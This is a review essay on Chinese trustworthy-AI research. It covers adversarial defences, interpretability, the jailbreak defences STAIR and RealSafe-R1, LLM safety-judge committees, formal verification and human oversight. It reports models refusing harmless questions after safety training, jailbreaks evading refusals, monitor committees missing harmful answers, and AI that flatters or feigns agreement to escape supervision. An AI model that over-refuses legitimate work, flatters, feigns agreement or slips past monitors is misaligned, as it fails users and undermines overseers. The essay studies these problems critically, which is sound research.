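L_k is the ordinary error of network k, F is the average prediction, and H(F) is its entropy, which is larger when the probability is more spread out. The numbers α and β weight the last two terms. The entropy term is essential because ED depends only on how each network divides probability among the wrong labels, not on how much it gives them in total, so ED cannot keep that total from shrinking to zero. Pang and colleagues prove that without the entropy term, the best solution is for every network to put all its probability on the correct label, so their predictions no longer differ.

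They tested ensembles of three small networks on standard datasets of small images. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the individual networks' average error rose from about 8.5 to 9.5 per cent, but the ensemble's error fell slightly, from 6.78 to 6.56 per cent. Under a common white-box attack, the ensemble's accuracy rose from 23.4 to 48.4 per cent. When the attacker could change the pixels twice as much, it rose from 6.6 to 30.4 per cent. The gain was much smaller on CIFAR-100, from 11.7 to 18.3 per cent, probably because the leftover probability is split among 99 wrong labels, leaving very little for each.

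These are real improvements, but an ensemble that is wrong about half the time under a mild attack is not safe enough to use in a car. The attack also used only ten steps, and an attacker could take more. Pang and colleagues write that no defence, including theirs, prevents errors once the changes to a picture are large enough. In that case, they suggest using the diversity measure to filter out suspicious pictures. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that the original tests also left out black-box attackers who adapt to the defence, although these are the attackers that reducing transfer should stop.

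### Most defences were soon broken

Zhu Jun co-authored both defences. In 2020 he wrote with Zhang Bo and colleagues that most defences against adversarial examples relied on trial and error, and that later attacks had soon broken many of them. They said an important reason was that deep learning only fits functions and has no human-like understanding of the problem. They saw this as another argument for developing third-generation AI.

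The admission is credible because it comes from people who had won prizes for such defences. The explanation is less convincing. Defenders publish first, so attackers can take their time studying the defence and need to find only one gap, and this would also be true of a hybrid system. A robustness score is an average over the attacks the designers thought of, so a system with a high score can still be broken by one they missed. A better theory of learning would not by itself change that.

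Other researchers kept the idea of diversity and changed the method. *Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries* (2021) describes a successor that trains each network on adversarial examples made with the other members of the ensemble. Measurement is still useful even though most defences are short-lived, because it is how researchers found out that the defences had failed. But a good score shows only that a model resists the attacks in the test.

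### Explaining a finished network

Robustness scores measure how often a network fails but don't show why. Zhang Bo and colleagues divide research on that question into two kinds. In one, researchers try to explain what a finished model does. In the other, they try to build models that people can understand from the start.

In 2018 another Tsinghua team worked on finished models. Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, looked for the parts of a network that matter for a single picture. Their main test case was VGG-16, an image classifier whose layers consist of channels, each of which responds to some feature of the picture. The team attached a gate to every channel. A gate is a number λ that multiplies the channel's output, so that 0 shuts the channel off and 1 leaves it alone. For each picture x they searched for the set of gates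 Λ that solves

$$\min_{\Lambda} \; L\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x;\Lambda)\big) + \gamma \sum_k |\lambda_k|_1, \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0$$

The first term is small when the gated network gives nearly the same probabilities as the original network. The second term increases with every open gate, and γ sets its weight. The channels whose gates stay open form the "critical path" for that picture. The search doesn't use the correct label, so if the network classifies a picture of a mountain as a dog, the path should show how it reached that result.

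On average, 13.5 per cent of the channels were enough to keep the network's top answer, whereas two simpler ways of choosing channels needed almost 90 per cent. Shutting off the most important hundredth of the chosen channels, or 0.13 per cent of the network, reduced top-choice accuracy by 33.84 per cent. The paths also bore some relation to what people notice. When the team sorted pictures of the same class into groups, hired workers found the groups based on paths more consistent than those based on ordinary network activity in 52 per cent of comparisons, and less consistent in 22 per cent.

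In the lower layers, the path for an adversarial image resembled the path for the original, but in the higher layers it came to resemble the path for the attacker's target class. Wang and colleagues used this to train a detector. With one training image per class, it had a 90.5 per cent chance of rating a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random genuine one, compared with 84.7 per cent for an earlier method. However, the detector relied on the target class being very different from the original. The path for a tabby cat altered to pass as a tiger cat was almost indistinguishable from the genuine path, and the team tested the detector only on attacks with randomly chosen targets. An attack that turned one speed limit into another might be just as hard to detect.

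It is also unclear whether a critical path explains the network's answer. The gates may take values up to 10, so the search can amplify a channel as well as silence it. It finds a small network that gives the same answer as the original network, which may have reached that answer differently. Zhang Bo and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the method, raised this doubt about all explanations of finished models. They wrote that such methods force an explanation on the model, and that whether it matches how the network actually works remains open to discussion. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) proposes choosing neurons by how much each one contributes to the output, and includes a proof that paths chosen this way behave linearly for inputs close to the original input.

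The Tsinghua group tried to build a model that is interpretable from the start, using pictures that came with text. The researchers extracted topics from the text and penalized the network during training when its features did not correspond to those topics. This pushes the network towards categories that people already have names for, but also limits it to what the text says about the pictures.

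### Outputs as sums of interactions

Zhang Quanshi, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, leads a more mathematical programme for explaining finished networks. It begins by hiding parts of an input in every possible combination and recording the output each time. Let v(x_S) be the output when only the parts in the set S are visible. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) gives the basic equation:

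$$v(x_S) = v(x_\emptyset) + \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq S} I(T)$$

Each I(T) is an interaction, the effect that appears only when all the parts in T are visible together. Suppose a network that scores film reviews gives 0 when every word is hidden, 2 for "good" alone, −0.5 for "not" alone and −3 for "not good". The interactions of "good" and "not" by themselves are 2 and −0.5, which add up to 1.5. The pair must therefore have an interaction of −4.5 to bring the total to −3, which shows that the network treats "not good" as a unit.

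*Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) adds a second type of interaction, which takes effect when any one of several parts is visible. For example, a network might respond the same way to "awful", "dreadful" or both. The technical note requires an explanation to be faithful, meaning that the interactions reproduce the output for every possible masking, and concise enough for people to read.

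The equation for faithfulness has a solution for any network, even one that produces random outputs, because an input with n parts has 2ⁿ maskings and there are 2ⁿ numbers to choose. Faithfulness is therefore no evidence about how a network works. Conciseness is evidence, because a few dozen interactions could not reproduce thousands of random outputs. If they do reproduce a network's outputs, the network must have a simple structure of some kind. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) reports a test of this on BERT, a language model from Google, using sentences from film reviews. Each sentence has 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) and therefore 32,768 maskings.

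The most serious objection to the programme comes from its own members. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, concede that there is no solid guarantee that the interactions represent meaningful concepts. But in tests on trained networks, they found that the interactions were few, carried over from one case to another and helped to distinguish classes. They describe this as partly in line with human intuition, which is a fair summary, since the bird unit in VGG-16 also helped to distinguish a class without detecting a meaningful concept.

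Noise is another difficulty. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) acknowledges that a small disturbance in the output can greatly change the interactions, especially those that involve many parts. Calculating one of these means adding and subtracting thousands of outputs, so small errors can add up. Li and Zhang use a procedure that estimates and removes the noise. It also divides the output between the two types of interaction in whatever way makes the explanation shortest. This is a sensible way to find a readable explanation, but some of the explanation's simplicity then comes from the search rather than the network.

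Researchers have since applied the method to large language models. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) uses it to study fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on chosen examples. A faithful explanation must still match the model's output for all 2ⁿ maskings. A 100-word passage has about 10³⁰ maskings, so in practice an explanation can cover only a few words or phrases at a time.

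### Language models that reason before they refuse

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) described Chinese research on robustness as strong but found little on the interpretability of the most advanced models, partly because much of the interpretability research used smaller ones. Zhu's group had already shifted to large models. With RealAI, a company that shares several researchers with Tsinghua, it tested how well Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V withstood doctored images.

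Language models are also vulnerable to "jailbreaks", which disguise harmful requests to get round the refusals that developers train into the models. Image classifiers have no close parallel to this weakness. *STAIR*, by Zhang Yichi, Zhang Siyuan and colleagues (2025), attributes it to ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to open its answer with an apology when a request looks bad. If a disguise prevents the apology, nothing else stops the model from answering. The team, which included Zhu, wanted models to analyse a request step by step before answering, but merely asking them to reason lowered the safety score of Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta, from 0.41 to 0.38 out of 1.

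The team first trained the model on examples of structured reasoning, which GPT-4o had written. The model then explored many lines of reasoning for each request, branching at every step, and rated its own final answers for helpfulness H and safety S, both between −1 and 1. The reward was

$$R = S \cdot H + 2S$$

Since this equals S × (H + 2), and H + 2 is always at least 1, the reward is positive for a safe answer and negative for an unsafe one. Helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer and lowers that of an unsafe one. For example, detailed instructions for a crime with S = −0.8 and H = 1 score −2.4, while a vague, useless answer with S = −0.8 and H = −0.5 scores −1.2. The team passed the rewards back to the individual steps, trained the model to prefer the better ones, and repeated the process three times.

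Llama's score against two kinds of jailbreak rose to 0.88, compared with 0.73 for the best rival method. It reached 0.94 when the model could also search among several lines of reasoning before answering, about the same as Claude 3.5, then a leading commercial model. On other measures of trustworthiness, accuracy on deliberately altered text rose from 58 to 69 per cent, and a score for handling private information rose from 0.42 to 0.74. Judges preferred the model's ordinary answers to GPT-4's in 39 per cent of cases, up from 26 per cent. After conventional safety training on example answers, the figure was 9 per cent.

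This result is better than the image defences achieved, because safety and usefulness improved together. But some of the old doubts still apply. Both kinds of jailbreak were older than the method, so nobody had designed them to defeat this sort of reasoning. The model also graded its own answers during training, so a danger it failed to recognise would not have lowered its reward.

Two months later, Zhang Yichi, Zeng Zihao and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, tried a simpler fix on smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model. DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, comparable to GPT-4o's. Zhang's team noticed that R1 often mentioned the risks of a request in its reasoning and then complied anyway. When they gave it detailed safety rules, it sometimes justified putting a request in a less restrictive category.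 So they gave R1 plainly harmful requests with a short instruction to refuse anything clearly wrong, kept the 15,000 responses that refused, and trained the smaller models on them.

In the largest of these models, with 32 billion parameters, the harmfulness score fell from 0.73 to 0.27 under one kind of jailbreak and from 0.61 to 0.10 under another. Its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems hardly changed. But the models also refused more harmless questions. Zhang Yichi and colleagues call this increase slight, but their own figures for a test called XSTest show a larger one.

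| Parameters in the model | Harmful questions refused, before and after | Harmless questions refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.5% → 85.5% | 18.0% → 72.0% |
| 7 billion | 35.5% → 98.0% | 8.4% → 88.8% |
| 8 billion | 24.5% → 87.0% | 6.8% → 35.6% |
| 14 billion | 24.5% → 87.0% | 4.8% → 23.6% |
| 32 billion | 26.5% → 81.0% | 4.8% → 18.8% |

The gap between the two refusal rates is a rough measure of how well a model tells harmful questions from harmless ones. It grew from 22 to 62 points in the 32-billion-parameter model but shrank from 27 to 9 in the 7-billion-parameter model, because the smaller model had learned to refuse almost everything. Mathematics scores could not have revealed this problem. The training data may be part of the reason for it, since they contained only harmful requests, each answered with a refusal.

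Anyone can download the repaired models, as they can the originals, which limits how long a repair lasts. DeepSeek warns in its report that further fine-tuning of a public model can weaken its built-in protections. It also credits part of R1's safety in its own service to a separate risk control system, which people running the model on their own computers would have to replace.

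## Verification, redundancy and human supervision as sources of trust

Engineers have long designed systems to limit the harm from components that may fail and that nobody can fully repair. DeepSeek's separate risk control system follows this practice. Several Chinese academicians came to AI from fields where the practice is well established, including He Jifeng, who worked on proving programs correct, and Wu Jiangxing, who worked on communications networks. Zheng Nanning, a specialist in computer vision, wants people to stay involved in a machine's decisions.

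### Proving that a program is correct

He Jifeng, an academician of the Chinese Academy of Sciences at East China Normal University, has a background in formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematics to prove what a program will do. CAICT and JD Explore Academy's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) credits him with introducing the concept of trustworthy (*kexin*) AI in China, at the 2017 Xiangshan Science Conference. CAICT later built standards work around the term, but it came from formal methods, where a program deserves trust, in a fairly exact sense, if someone has proved that it meets its specification.

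For such a proof, the program and the specification both have to be statements in the same logic. In the theory that He Jifeng developed with the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, a program is a statement P that relates the values v before it runs to the values v′ afterwards. The specification S is another statement about the same values. The program is correct if P implies S in every case:

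$$\forall v, v' :\; P(v, v') \Rightarrow S(v, v')$$

The specification for a program that controls a train's doors might be that the doors open only if the speed is zero. The program reads the speed. If the speed is zero, it does what the driver has requested, and otherwise it keeps the doors closed. The proof has two cases. At zero speed the doors are allowed to open, so the program can't violate the specification, and at any other speed they stay closed. The two cases cover every possible speed, including those no tester would think of trying.

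A proof covers only what the specification mentions. If the specification requires only that a train's doors stay closed while it is moving, a program that never opens them would also pass, so the engineers need a further requirement that the doors open at stations. And if a faulty sensor reports zero speed while the train is moving, the doors can open and passengers can fall out, even though the proof is still valid.

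Learned models are difficult to verify. Joseph Sifakis won the Turing Award for model checking, in which a computer searches every state that a system can reach. In Shanghai in October 2025, he said that the method needs a mathematical model of the system's behaviour and that nobody can extract one from a neural network. Model checking therefore cannot verify that an AI system will "never harm humans", as Harry Wu reported in *Turing Award Laureate* (2025).

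This is too strong if taken literally, because anyone who has a neural network's weights can write the network down exactly as a mathematical function. But we lack a description short enough to reason about. Many networks consist of units that either pass a signal on or block it, and a proof may have to treat each combination of settings as a separate case. A hundred such units have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Verification programs can rule out most of these in bulk, but they struggle with networks as large as those used in practice.

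The specification is probably the harder half. Engineers can state precisely that no change of up to ε in any pixel may alter the label that a classifier f gives to a photograph x:

$$\forall x' :\; \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x)$$

Researchers have proved for small networks that no change within a set limit to a particular photograph will alter the label the network gives it. Such a proof is worth more than a good robustness score because it also covers attacks within that limit that nobody has invented yet. But it applies to only one photograph, and if the network mislabelled the original, it will mislabel the altered copies too. To prove that a model will "never harm humans", someone would first have to define harm in terms of the model's numerical inputs and outputs.

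*可信人工智能系统的质量属性与实践*, by Li, Liu and colleagues at Nanjing University, starts from the problem that the criteria for trusting ordinary software do not fully describe what people want from AI. They went through 34 earlier reviews and found 21 qualities that researchers associate with trustworthy AI. Most of the work concerned *anquan* and privacy. A proof can establish that a program has some of these qualities, but only after each one is defined.

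Formal methods may therefore be more useful for the software around a model than for the model itself. The proof about the train doors doesn't depend on who or what requests that they open, so if a neural network replaced the driver, they would still stay closed while the sensor showed that the train was moving. The same approach would work for a limit on temperature or on the size of a bank transfer, because ordinary instruments and records can establish whether the limit has been reached. It helps much less with pedestrians, because a network has to recognise the pedestrian before the proven program can respond.

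He Jifeng's university, East China Normal University, has held a summer school on trustworthy software since 2004, and the 2025 theme was "Formal Verification and Trustworthy AI" (*2025 ECNU International Summer School on Trustworthy Software Successfully Held*, 2025). Combining formal verification with AI is more practical than it was in 2017. Few programs have ever had proofs, mainly because experts took so long to write them, but language models can now write very long proofs that a computer checks. A company could ask a model for a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, and then trust the program without having to trust the model.

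### Components that vote

Wu Jiangxing is an academician of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and directs a national research centre for digital switching in Zhengzhou. In *Cyberspace Endogenous Safety and Security* (2022), he argues that hidden flaws and backdoors, which he calls "dark functions", cannot be completely eliminated in theory or in practice. He concludes that protection should come from the structure of the system itself, which he calls endogenous security (*neisheng anquan*, 内生安全).

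His main design is dynamic heterogeneous redundancy. The system sends each input to several components that do the same job but are built differently, for example with different processors and operating systems. A voting program compares their answers and passes on the majority answer. If a component's answers repeatedly differ from the rest, the system replaces it with one from a reserve. These replacements also hinder attackers, who may have spent weeks studying a component that is no longer in use.

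Voting among redundant components works the same way whether a wrong answer comes from a worn-out chip or an intruder. This fits Wu's argument, in *Problems and solutions regarding generalized functional safety in cyberspace* (2022), that engineers can no longer treat accidents and attacks as separate problems. It also fits the word *anquan*, which means both safety and security.

How much the vote helps depends on whether the components fail independently. Suppose that three components answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong is

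$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028$$

If three components are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and fail independently, their majority vote is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. If they always fail together, the figure stays at 10 per cent and the extra components bring no benefit. Real systems fall between these cases. If the components fail together on half of the questions and independently on the other half, the majority is wrong 6.4 per cent of the time. Adding two more components of the same kind would reduce this only to 5.4 per cent, because shared failures alone account for 5 percentage points, however many components vote.

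Disagreement is also a useful warning. In the independent case, the majority is wrong on 28 questions in every 1,000, but one component gives the right answer on 27 of these and so disagrees with the others. However, the components also disagree on 243 questions that the majority gets right, and no system can replace a component after every disagreement. Voting suits ordinary hardware better because hardware faults are rare. If each component failed once in 10,000 questions, disagreements would be uncommon and wrong majorities almost unknown.

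The design has performed well in hardware tests. In *Design and Implementation of Microcontroller Based on Dynamic Heterogeneous Redundancy Architecture*, Ouyang, Song and Lan applied it to a microcontroller, the kind of small computer that runs a household appliance. Its resistance to attack improved more than a hundredfold in tests with deliberately planted faults, while its response time increased by about 1 per cent. For internet-connected cars, *Security&safety issues and endogenous security for intelligent connected vehicles* reports that the design suppressed 100 per cent of "differential-mode" faults, which are faults that the components do not share. This mainly shows that the voting worked, since two sound components will always outvote a single faulty one. The figure does not cover shared faults, which are the dangerous ones.

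Wu now applies the idea to AI. He lectured on the endogenous security of trustworthy AI systems in October 2025, and the School of Computer Science and Information Engineering's *Academic Report Notices* (2025) listed adversarial attacks, robustness and the privacy of data in large models among the subjects. The phrase has spread further than the design, and others use it without implying a vote among components. *WAIC2025：AI加速重构产业生态* (Song and Chen, 2025) reported that Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory called for research on *neisheng anquan* at the World AI Conference in July 2025. National documents now refer to AI's "endogenous safety risks".

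Neural networks are hard to make independent because they learn from similar data by similar methods. Adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another, as they did from Inception v4 to Inception v3. If an attack makes each of three components wrong 60 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, the majority will be wrong 65 per cent of the time even if the errors are independent, so voting is worse than using a single component. With many possible labels, networks that are all wrong may still give different answers, and their disagreement can reveal the attack. The Tsinghua ensembles relied on this, as their members were trained to disagree about wrong answers.

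*HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, tested the voting part of the design on language models. Five models answered 5,000 prompts, 30 per cent of them malicious. Three smaller models then judged whether each answer was harmful, and two votes were enough to flag it. The team drew the judges from a pool of six models and tried all 20 possible committees. For comparison, it also tried a committee of three copies of Meta's Llama 3.1. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, supplied the reference verdicts.

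In each cell below, the first figure is the median for the mixed committees and the second is for the three copies of Llama.

| Model that answered | Flagged answers that were harmful | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 52.5%, 43.6% | 43.6%, 49.6% | 3.5%, 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 28.7%, 23.6% | 41.4%, 51.4% | 4.7%, 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 8.6%, 8.9% | 21.6%, 30.6% | 2.9%, 3.2% |
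| Qwen3-14B | 23.1%, 32.8% | 49.5%, 37.9% | 10.8%, 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.0%, 34.0% | 68.2%, 36.6% | 12.9%, 4.8% |

The mixed committees did not do better on every measure for any of the five models. On the two GLM models they raised fewer false alarms but missed more harmful answers. On the two Qwen models they caught more harmful answers, but false alarms more than doubled. Majority voting may be one reason for the misses, because it amplifies whatever the voters usually do. If three independent judges each catch 40 per cent of harmful answers, the majority will catch only 35 per cent, though Chen and colleagues say that real judges are not independent.

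The comparison also does not separate the effect of diversity from that of judge quality. Llama may be a better or worse judge than the average member of the pool, and a fairer test would have included committees of three copies of each of the other five models. The reference verdicts are another weak point. They matched a second AI model's verdicts on 99 of 100 answers, but only nine of the 100 were judged harmful by either model. Qwen3-235B also belongs to the same family as one of the judges and two of the models that wrote the answers, and the experiment could not reveal any blind spot they share.

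The number of judges who flagged an answer was more informative than the verdict. On average, answers flagged by more judges were more likely to be harmful. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend the method for sorting answers by risk, not as a complete safeguard, and would send the riskier ones to a person.

### Keeping a person involved

Zheng Nanning, an academician of engineering at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the best-known Chinese argument for involving people in AI systems. In *Hybrid-augmented intelligence*, Zheng, Liu and Ren (2017) argue that many human problems are uncertain, fragile and open-ended, and that machines cannot completely replace people "no matter how intelligent" they become. They conclude that AI should include either people or models of how people think. The paper appeared a few months before the State Council's 2017 plan called for hybrid systems with "the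 human in the loop".

In one version, a person works with the machine and can correct it. For example, a program might mark a shadow on a scan, while a doctor who knows that the patient once had pneumonia decides whether it matters. In the other, engineers build a model of human cognition into the machine, and no one needs to be present. Zheng and colleagues discuss intuitive reasoning, models of cause and effect, and memory that changes with experience, and they apply some of these ideas to self-driving cars. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road will brake in case a child follows. A car with a suitable model of cause and effect might do the same, even if it had never encountered that street or ball.

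The argument for human supervision is incomplete, because even if no machine can replace people completely, a person may not improve a given decision. A doctor supervising a program, for example, helps only by knowing something the program does not and speaking up when the two disagree.

People supervising AI often don't speak up. In *How is "Trust" Between Humans and Machines Possible?*, Wang and Liu, philosophers at Zheng's university, argue that what we call trust in AI is really dependence, based on an expectation that the system will perform well. People cannot see how the system reaches its answers and tend to credit it with human feelings, so this dependence easily becomes a false sense of security. When something goes wrong, responsibility is divided among so many people that nobody clearly bears it. The paper explains how over-trust could arise, but it reports no experiment and does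 not measure how common over-trust is.

Over-trust can cancel the benefit of human supervision. Suppose a machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time and its supervisor independently misses one error in ten. Errors then get through on 1 per cent of decisions. If the supervisor has learned to approve everything, they fail whenever the machine does, and errors get through on 10 per cent of decisions. A more accurate machine may encourage this habit, since someone who has approved 999 correct answers in a row has little reason to study the next one closely.

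Speed also limits human supervision. Someone who spent ten seconds on each of 10,000 decisions would need almost 28 hours, while a program might make that many in a minute. In such cases, requiring a person to approve every decision either slows the system to human speed or turns approval into a formality.

Wang and Liu propose "meaningful human control" as a remedy, with two conditions. "Tracking" requires the system's behaviour to respond to human values and moral reasons, and "tracing" requires a clear line of responsibility from what the system does to particular people. Neither condition requires anyone to watch every decision, which is an advantage. But tracing could simply produce someone to blame, such as a night-shift operator who is named as responsible but has no time to intervene and therefore no control. Tracking is also difficult to achieve, because engineers do not yet know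 how to guarantee that a machine will respond to moral reasons.

A better reply to the objection is that people should review only the decisions where they are likely to help. The Fudan experiment gives a rough idea of the work involved. Its published rates imply that about 310 of Qwen3.5-9B's 5,000 answers were harmful. A typical mixed committee would send people roughly 800 answers to check, including about 210 of the harmful ones. Three copies of Llama would send only about 340, including about 110 harmful ones. The mixed committee therefore gives reviewers more than twice as much work but finds almost twice as many harmful answers, which may be worthwhile for a company with enough staff.

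Human review is still only a partial solution. About three quarters of the 800 flagged answers would be false alarms, and reviewers who see mostly false alarms may begin to dismiss the real ones. About 100 harmful answers would never reach a reviewer.

People can also leave the individual steps to the machine if something else checks the result, as Lean did with Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The supervisor then needs to choose the right problem and make sure that the formal statement expresses it. Without such a checker, losing track of the steps is much more dangerous.

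In Zheng's recent account of the future, people also act mainly at the start. Song and Chen report that he divided the development of AI into four stages at the World AI Conference in July 2025. In the first, people gave machines knowledge and rules. In the second, people chose by hand the features of the data that machines should learn from. In the present stage, deep learning, machines learn from raw data and labels. In the next, which he calls "intent-driven" intelligence, machines will perceive and understand the world as people do and work from the tasks and goals that people give them, achieving general AI.

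This is closer to the second version of his 2017 proposal, in which the machine contains a model of human thinking, than to the first. He still directs a national laboratory for human-machine hybrid intelligence, so he has not abandoned the idea of keeping a person in the loop. But someone who only sets the goal cannot correct each decision along the way. If a hospital manager tells such a machine to shorten the waiting list, it has to infer that the manager does not want the sickest patients removed from it.

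## Machines with values of their own, as proposed by Song-Chun Zhu and Zeng Yi

The manager could add a rule against removing the sickest patients. The machine might then shorten the list by giving everyone a two-minute appointment, and a rule against that would leave other loopholes open. Song-Chun Zhu and Zeng Yi, who both lead research institutes in Beijing, want the machine to understand what people value and to act on values of its own. Zeng's group argues that outside supervision will never be enough for very capable systems.

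A machine can understand people's values without holding them, as a con artist understands what victims value. Zhu's best-known experiment is about understanding values, while Zeng's group has tried to build machines that care about others, so far in very simple simulated worlds.

### Zhu's crow

Song-Chun Zhu (a different person from Tsinghua's Zhu Jun) is a computer scientist at Peking University who taught for many years at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *AI*, a long essay from those years, he compares today's systems to parrots, which repeat what they have heard often enough, and he would prefer them to be more like crows. Crows in Japan have learned to drop nuts on pedestrian crossings, wait for cars to crack them, and collect them when a red light stops the traffic. They do this without thousands of labelled examples, and they can't learn about traffic through repeated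 failure because the first failure would kill them.

Zhu calls deep learning "big data for small tasks". A face-recognition program, for example, may learn from billions of pictures and still only be able to recognise faces. His alternative, "small data for big tasks", would train a system on many tasks with little data for each, so that what it learned about space, causes and people in one task would help with the next. The contrast is dated, since language models trained on enormous amounts of text now do a huge range of tasks, but Zhu's point about values doesn't depend on it.

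A crow looks for food without being told to, because its needs determine what it does and even what it notices. Zhu therefore thinks that an autonomous agent must contain a value function u, which gives every outcome a number, so that u(A) > u(B) whenever the agent prefers A to B. Such numbers exist only if the preferences do not run in circles, as they would if the agent preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. When preferences are not circular, values resemble height on a map, and acting on them resembles walking uphill. A robot can learn these heights by watching people fold clothes, with a crumpled dress at the bottom and a neatly folded one at the top.

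At a meeting of DARPA, the American defence research agency, Zhu told the other experts that ancient Chinese wisdom could contribute to machine ethics. He bases his view of moral values on the early form of the character *de* (德, "virtue"), which combines a crossroads, standing for choice, with a heart and a sign that he reads as ten watching eyes. He takes the eyes to mean that society determines what is right. He concludes that a robot should predict how other people would react to an action, and go ahead if they would approve.

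The character is the source of Zhu's account of where a machine's morals come from, but it is not evidence that the account is correct. Ten onlookers may approve of something cruel, and a machine that acts to win approval may learn to flatter, a familiar problem with training on human ratings. Zhu compares his rule to Kant's ethics, but Kant asked whether everyone could act on the same principle, not whether bystanders would approve.

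### Robots that learn their commander's priorities

Zhu also cites the conversations between Confucius and his students, in which both sides asked questions. He thinks machines should learn like this, with each side keeping track of what the other knows and wants. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022), a Science Robotics paper with Zhu as senior author, tested a small version of such a conversation.

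A volunteer played a browser game as the commander of three robot scouts, who had to cross an unknown map of 400 squares. The scouts had four goals: to arrive quickly, investigate suspicious devices, explore the map and collect gold. Each goal had a weight showing how much it was worth, and the four weights added up to 1. Only the commander knew the weights, so the scouts started by assuming that each was 0.25. In each round, every scout proposed a route, the commander accepted or rejected it, and the scouts revised their estimate of the weights before moving on. A game lasted about 16 rounds.

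The scouts assumed that a commander would usually accept a proposal that served the true weights. They estimated the probability of acceptance as

$$p(\text{accept } i) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\theta \cdot f(i)}}{e^{\beta\,\theta \cdot f(i)} + e^{\beta\,\theta \cdot f(\neg i)}}$$

Here θ is the list of weights, f(i) is the expected progress towards each goal if the plan includes proposal i, and f(¬i) is the progress without it. The number β measures how consistently the commander picks the better option. Suppose a detour gains two units of gold but takes one unit of time, and β is 4. With equal weights of 0.25, the detour is worth 2 × 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25, and the scouts expect the commander to accept it with a probability of 73 per cent. If the commander rejects it, they shift weight from gold to time. With weights of 0.1 for gold and 0.4 for time, the detour is worth −0.2 and the probability falls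 to 31 per cent, which fits the rejection better.

The scouts also assumed that the commander was trying to teach them. A commander can accept or reject three proposals in eight different combinations, and a helpful one will choose the combination that moves the scouts' estimate closest to the truth. So the scouts could learn from the seven combinations the commander had not chosen, much as a listener who hears "I like warm coffee" infers that the speaker doesn't like it hot.

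Yuan and colleagues analysed the games of 135 students at two Californian universities, after excluding 19 who failed attention checks and 13 statistical outliers. They divided the students into three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposed routes. The second also got a brief reason, such as that a route was among the fastest. The third got all of this plus a fuller explanation, including what the scout would give up.

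The team compared the scouts' ranking of the four goals with the true one, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would produce. The scores were about 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones, though the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Ignoring ties, a score of 0.5 means the scouts put about three quarters of the pairs of goals in the right order, and 0.2 means three fifths. The scouts used the same learning method in all three groups, so the explanations must have helped by improving the students' feedback.

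The students in turn had to guess what the scouts currently believed. They did best with full explanations and did not improve during the game without any. Explanations did not significantly change how much the students trusted the scouts. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the scouts always reached their destination and could hardly make a catastrophic mistake.

The experiment shows that a robot can learn a person's priorities in about 20 minutes from very little feedback, which is a useful ability. But the alignment was "two-way" only in that each side learned about the other, since only the scouts' values changed. Those values were only an estimate of what the person wanted, although Science and Technology Daily's *Fostering Robots' Value Alignment with Humans* (2022) described the work as giving machines a "heart".

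### Zeng's route from self to empathy

In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that supervision, including training on human preferences, will fail with superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in almost every field. People will not be able to judge its work well enough to correct it, and it may learn to feign agreement. They also argue that even before superintelligence exists, a system that follows constraints without understanding them will fail in situations its supervisors did not foresee.

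Zeng Yi and colleagues draw on Wang Yangming, a Confucian philosopher of the Ming dynasty, to explain the limits of training AI on human feedback. Wang summed up his teaching in four sentences, which say roughly that the mind in itself is neither good nor evil, that good and evil appear when the will moves, that people innately know which is which, and that self-cultivation means doing good and removing evil. Zeng and colleagues compare an untrained AI to the first sentence and an AI trained on human data, which contain both good and evil, to the second. They see training on human feedback as an attempt to reach the third. They think it cannot succeed, because knowing good from evil requires understanding, which requires thought, which in turn requires a self.

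Wang's sentences give this argument its structure, but they don't support its main step, the claim that thought requires a self. Designers have to put moral knowledge into a machine, whereas Wang believed that people already have it. The claim rests instead on Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". Descartes argued that anyone who is thinking must exist, which does not show that a machine needs a model of itself in order to think. The claim has also become harder to defend since a language model did much of the work of proving the Riemann hypothesis.

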